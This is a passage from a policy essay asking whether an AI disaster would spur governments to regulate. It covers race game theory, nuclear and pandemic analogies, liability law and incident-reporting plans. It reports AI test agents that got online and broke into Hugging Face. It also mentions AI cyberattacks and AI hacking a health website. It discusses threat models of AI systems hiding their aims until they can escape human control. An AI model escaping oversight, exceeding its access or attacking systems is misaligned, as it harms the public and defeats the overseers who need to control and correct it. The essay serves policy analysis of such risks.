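The toy example leaves out the outcome in which neither side deploys. Tan's comparison assumes that the rival will go ahead, and only under that assumption does the size of the catastrophe cancel out. If both hold back, each gets 0, because there is no prize and no catastrophe. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 50 minus the loss.

| Expected loss | Both hold back | Deploy while the rival holds back | Both race | Hold back while the rival deploys |
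|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 20 | −30 | −80 |
| 150 | 0 | −50 | −100 | −150 |

With an expected loss of 80, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both sides race and end up with −30. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side follows its own interest and both do worse than if they had cooperated. With an expected loss of 150, each side does best by matching its rival, racing if the rival races and holding back if the rival holds back. If each side trusts the other to hold back, neither has a reason to break the agreement.

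Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon reached this conclusion for the research organisation RAND in 2025. They find that restraint can be stable once the expected harm from losing control of AGI exceeds the advantage of getting there first, which in the toy example means a loss above 100. A warning shot that raised both governments' estimates of that loss from 80 to 150 could therefore make stable restraint possible.

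Tan replies that their analysis describes the choice before a race starts, and that this one has already started. Algebra can't settle this disagreement, which is about what each government believes the other would do, but inspections might. Tan agrees that reliable monitoring would let the leading government relax while its rival was years behind, but expects trouble near the finish, when a government that saw its rival about to succeed might rush out something unsafe.

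The assumption that the winner takes everything is also doubtful. Google released a popular chatbot months after OpenAI did and is still in business. Tan would say that AGI is different because it would give its owner dominance in every field, including war. That may be true, but if governments come to expect something closer to ordinary competition, much of the suicide region disappears.

Events in 2026 are weak evidence against the idea that warnings speed up AI development. OpenAI paused some of its training after the break-in at Hugging Face. *‘Hit the Brakes’* (Conley, 2026) reports that in September Amodei, one of Tan's own examples, published an essay urging developers to slow the growth in AI's capabilities, and cited recent cyberattacks by AI models as a reason. But a company that expected its rivals to ignore such a call could make it and carry on as before. Several of the politicians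 and journalists Conley quotes concluded that Congress should impose a slowdown.

### The pandemic as a test case

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Nate Soares (2022) doubted that an AI disaster would change much. At the time, he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone. He treated COVID-19 as a warning shot for engineered pandemics and looked at how governments had responded. The pandemic killed millions of people, yet the United States was still funding the sort of risky virus research that some scientists suspect caused it. Soares saw little reason to expect governments to respond better to a smaller warning about AI.

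He considered two replies, but neither persuaded him. One was that governments might need to do something different about AI, and perhaps something easier. The other was that they might respond sensibly if enough senior advisers understood the problem.

Birkland's work suggests a third explanation. Readers who discussed the post could name hardly anyone who was campaigning seriously for pandemic prevention, and one group they mentioned had posted on its website that its operations were on hold. In that respect the pandemic was more like a hurricane than an oil spill. It was also slow and long, and nobody has proved how it began. Governments spent enormous sums on vaccines and on keeping people fed because they were responding to the immediate harm, much as Congress does when it sends relief money after a storm.

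Soares was also writing less than three years after the pandemic began. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind in China and certain other countries, and a pause at home until officials had written new rules. The same month, members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement. The pandemic did eventually have some effect on policy, but this took more than five years, even though it was a far larger disaster than a week without electricity. If Hinton is right about how fast AI is moving, a response that slow would come too late to be of much use.

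### Was it the AI?

Many people object to any comparison between AI and nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply lessons from nuclear technology to AI. Critics point out that AI is useful for almost everything, is hard to detect, and is largely in private hands. Hatz thinks the comparison is still worth making because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. Not all the differences count against Hinton's argument. The one that weakens it most is that people may not agree that AI caused the disaster.

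A blackout might come from a human attacker using AI, an AI agent acting on its own, or an ordinary fault in a system that happened to contain some AI. All three could look much the same to outsiders. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved bizarrely in 2023, the pseudonymous writer Gwern remarked that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". He thought that some people would see a warning where others saw a small bug that engineers could easily fix. A reader quoted this in reply to *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, an essay in which the campaigner Holly Elmore argues that the world has already wasted several warnings because even experts could not agree on what was happening.

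Some events would be harder to explain away. One contributor to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests catching a model defeating security measures in a way that makes sense only as an attempt to escape. The contributor thinks this is unlikely to happen and adds that milder versions would look innocent.

The Hugging Face break-in came fairly close, and it also shows that an AI incident can be easier to investigate than a reactor accident. The agents left tens of thousands of messages, so METR could work out much of what they had been trying to do, whereas nobody could look inside the core at Three Mile Island for three years. But METR could read the messages because OpenAI had the records and handed them over. If criminals carried out an attack by running a copied model on rented computers, investigators might have no records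 to read.

The law can make the exact cause of a disaster matter less. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that the operator of a nuclear plant can be liable for harm done by outsiders if it failed to secure the plant. Under a similar rule for AI, a company that showed a human hacker had given the orders would still have to show that it had taken reasonable care to stop people from using its model that way.

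### Can the law keep up?

AI models change faster than nuclear reactors. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took about twenty months to spell out its main new requirements, and the plants they covered were still there. An AI law that took as long would apply to models that did not exist at the time of the accident. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) notes that OpenAI raised its rating of the danger from its leading models, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, from low to medium in little more than half a year.

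Quick repairs can also take away the pressure for a law. By the end of August 2026, OpenAI had monitoring software that it thought would have caught the July break-in early. This was good for safety but gave Congress one less reason to hurry.

On the other hand, a law does not have to describe the technology. Aviation manufacturers must demonstrate safety, and regulators do not rewrite that principle each time someone invents a new wing. Hinton's proposal that a company should prove its model safe before release is a rule of this kind. The test itself would be harder to write, because people who understand the newest models would have to revise it constantly. A regulator can do that much faster than a legislature, but only if the legislature has already created the regulator.

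### Software that spreads

Chernobyl's fallout spread across Europe, but governments knew where their reactors were and could close the dangerous ones, as Italy did. An AI model is a large file of numbers. If its developer publishes the file or a thief copies it, no government can recall it or be sure that every copy has been deleted.

This is a disadvantage, though people can overstate it. Training the most capable models and running them at scale takes large numbers of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. Hatz describes several proposals to control the supply of chips as governments control uranium and plutonium. One of them, "Chips for Peace", would share the benefits of AI with countries that regulate it and restrict chip supplies to countries that refuse. Controls on chips would do little about a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

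A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can also change it for every customer within hours, whereas Soviet engineers needed years to modify their reactors. And because people in many countries use the same few models, foreign governments would find it harder to dismiss an AI accident as somebody else's problem, the way American officials dismissed Chernobyl. If an American model caused a blackout in part of Brazil, German officials would probably discover that companies in their country were using it too.

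### Rivals with something to gain

When Italy gave up nuclear power, France gained a customer for its electricity but no leverage over Italy. Giving up a lead in AI could hurt a country much more, both in trade and in war. A disaster might also make some leaders want AI more. If an AI system could shut down a power grid, generals would see its military value as well as its danger. Hiroshima had a similar effect on Stalin, who put the Soviet bomb project on an emergency footing within two weeks.

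Hiroshima also prompted the most ambitious attempt to stop an arms race before it began. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under the control of an international body. Hatz explains that some historians see 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when leaders took such ideas seriously. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as a way to preserve America's lead. China would respond similarly to any proposal to freeze AI while American companies are ahead.

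The two superpowers agreed to the 1963 test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite their rivalry, because both saw an advantage in them. Hatz cites work by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the two governments agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons only after each could destroy the other. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will make a comparable deal on AI until they share some idea of what a stable balance would look like.

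Cooperation on safety is a smaller step, but it can still require trust. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, also cited by Hatz, studied American attempts to share nuclear safety methods with Russia and China. Simple methods were easy to share, but complex ones required engineers to work closely together, which risked exposing secrets, so the governments needed to trust each other first. A hotline for AI incidents needs little trust, but showing a rival how to contain a frontier model might reveal a good deal about how the model works.

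### Would the first disaster be one we could recover from?

Hinton's argument depends on a disaster bad enough to frighten leaders but mild enough to leave them time to act. A reactor accident can be horrifying, but physical limits keep it from killing everyone. A 1975 American study, which Ortega cites, estimated that the worst plausible accident would cause about 3,000 deaths in the short term and tens of thousands from cancer later.

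AI has no obvious upper limit of that kind. Tan's examples of possible warning shots include a trading program that sets off a financial crash, a program that cuts power to hospitals to balance the grid, and terrorists who use a model to design a new disease. The first two could stop within days, but a disease could keep spreading long after everyone had understood the warning.

Early writers on AI safety, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, tended to expect no useful warning, because they thought an AI system with the goal of escaping human control would behave well until it was strong enough to succeed. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this now looks less likely, partly because AI abilities have developed unevenly. A system can be very good at breaking into computers but poor at hiding the break-in.

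The AI break-ins of 2026 support the post, since none of them did irreparable damage. In most technologies, small accidents are far more common than big ones, so the first serious AI disaster will probably be survivable. But the systems that get caught are the clumsy ones, so a long run of small failures is weak evidence of what a more careful system would do, and companies will train their next models not to repeat the failures they have seen.

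### Hoping for a disaster

People who believe that only a disaster will make governments act may be tempted to look forward to one. The AI executive in Stuart Russell's story apparently did look forward to one. Elmore's title compares such people to settlers waiting for the cavalry.

One objection to letting a small disaster happen is that people would die. Even a power cut can kill people. Epidemiologists attributed about 90 extra deaths in New York City to the blackout of 2003, which lasted little more than a day there. Someone who held back a safety measure so that the world would learn from a small disaster would be accepting certain harm for the sake of an uncertain political benefit, and trusting that the disaster stayed small.

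An AI disaster might not teach governments the right lesson. Elmore recalls that ChatGPT convinced her at once that human-level AI would arrive in her lifetime, but only because she had spent years working out what that would mean. Most legislators have not done that work. After a disaster, they would be learning what AI is and deciding what to do about it in the same two weeks, while lobbyists pressed them.

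Frightened legislators turn to proposals that already exist. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and it included surveillance powers that officials had wanted for years. Kingdon's point about ready proposals, usually presented as advice to reformers, applies equally to people with bad proposals.

Some critics think AI companies would benefit most. Doctorow (2026) warns in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products* that if governments accept superintelligence as a threat to human existence, they will have to exempt the largest companies from competition law so that the companies can agree to slow down together. Matt Stoller argues in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026) that letting AI's builders decide how society governs them is the more immediate danger. He would rather apply ordinary rules on negligence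 and fraud.

Doctorow and Stoller are right to be suspicious, given how coal and oil interests used Chernobyl. But Doctorow's conclusion doesn't follow, because a government can order every company to meet a safety standard without letting the companies strike a deal among themselves. Stoller's remedy is weak for a different reason. Negligence law mostly works after somebody has been hurt, so it suits a blackout much better than a disaster that leaves no one to sue.

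### What to have ready

Ortega, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, has proposed one of the more complete plans for handling AI incidents. It borrows from American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biology. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured, evidence-based argument that the model does not pose an extreme threat. The company might claim, for example, that the model cannot help a technically skilled person without security expertise to find and exploit weaknesses in realistic software.

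An incident is then any event that weakens one of those claims, even if nobody is hurt. The company must tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency can coordinate an emergency response. To investigate the cause, the agency may test the model extensively, see some of its inner workings and read the company's documents. It can also order every relevant company to fix the weakness, including those that have not yet had an accident.

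That last power would have been valuable after Davis-Besse, when staff at one plant learned a lesson that never reached staff at the others. The definition is also good, and leaves less room for argument than the one in California's SB 53. A company that had claimed its test agents could not reach the internet would have had to report them as soon as it saw them get online. OpenAI saw this in late May, about six weeks before the attack.

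However, the plan as written covers only publicly released models, so it would have missed OpenAI's test. Ortega notes that companies could also write such cases for internal use, which looks essential after July 2026. Because companies would write their own cases and a vague claim is hard to weaken, someone outside the company needs the power to reject a case that commits the company to too little.

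Legislators would also have to decide whether one agency should both investigate and regulate. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and the Federal Aviation Administration makes the rules, so investigators are free to conclude that the rules were at fault. Japan's experience before Fukushima is a good argument for separating the two roles.

Liability law needs less invention. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case in which a tugboat owner breached its duty of care by not carrying a working radio receiver. Most tugboats did without one, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo at risk. A court could reason the same way about an AI company that owned monitoring software and did not switch it on. Kierans and colleagues also suggest limiting the liability of companies that meet high safety standards, as the United States has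 done for nuclear operators since 1957. A limit might persuade companies to accept certification, but it would also weaken the deterrent that Tan thinks could slow the race, so legislators should set it high.

Companies can regulate themselves without waiting for a disaster or for government action. In an October 2026 opinion piece, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj calls the leading AI firms "hostages of one another" because a disaster at one could ruin them all. He cites an AI system that hacked an Australian government health website as a sign of what is coming, and recommends the nuclear industry as a model of self-regulation.

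The inspectorate that American utilities set up within a year of Three Mile Island is in part a good model for AI companies. It was effective, though a regulator backed it. The utilities also had local monopolies, so one in Ohio lost nothing by telling one in Pennsylvania how to run a reactor more safely. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and each might hope to gain from the other's disgrace. They could still share reports of security failures, which reveal less about their products than most of what they would want to keep secret.

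*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that hardly anyone is planning for ambiguous incidents, which are the most likely kind. The most useful preparations are mundane. A legislature could name investigators now and give them the right to enter a data centre or control room on the first day of an incident. It could decide which findings would oblige a company to suspend a model before anyone knows whose model it will be. It could also require utilities, banks and AI companies to keep detailed logs for at least a year. If a utility wipes its records after a month, investigators may never learn whether an AI agent was in the system when the power failed.
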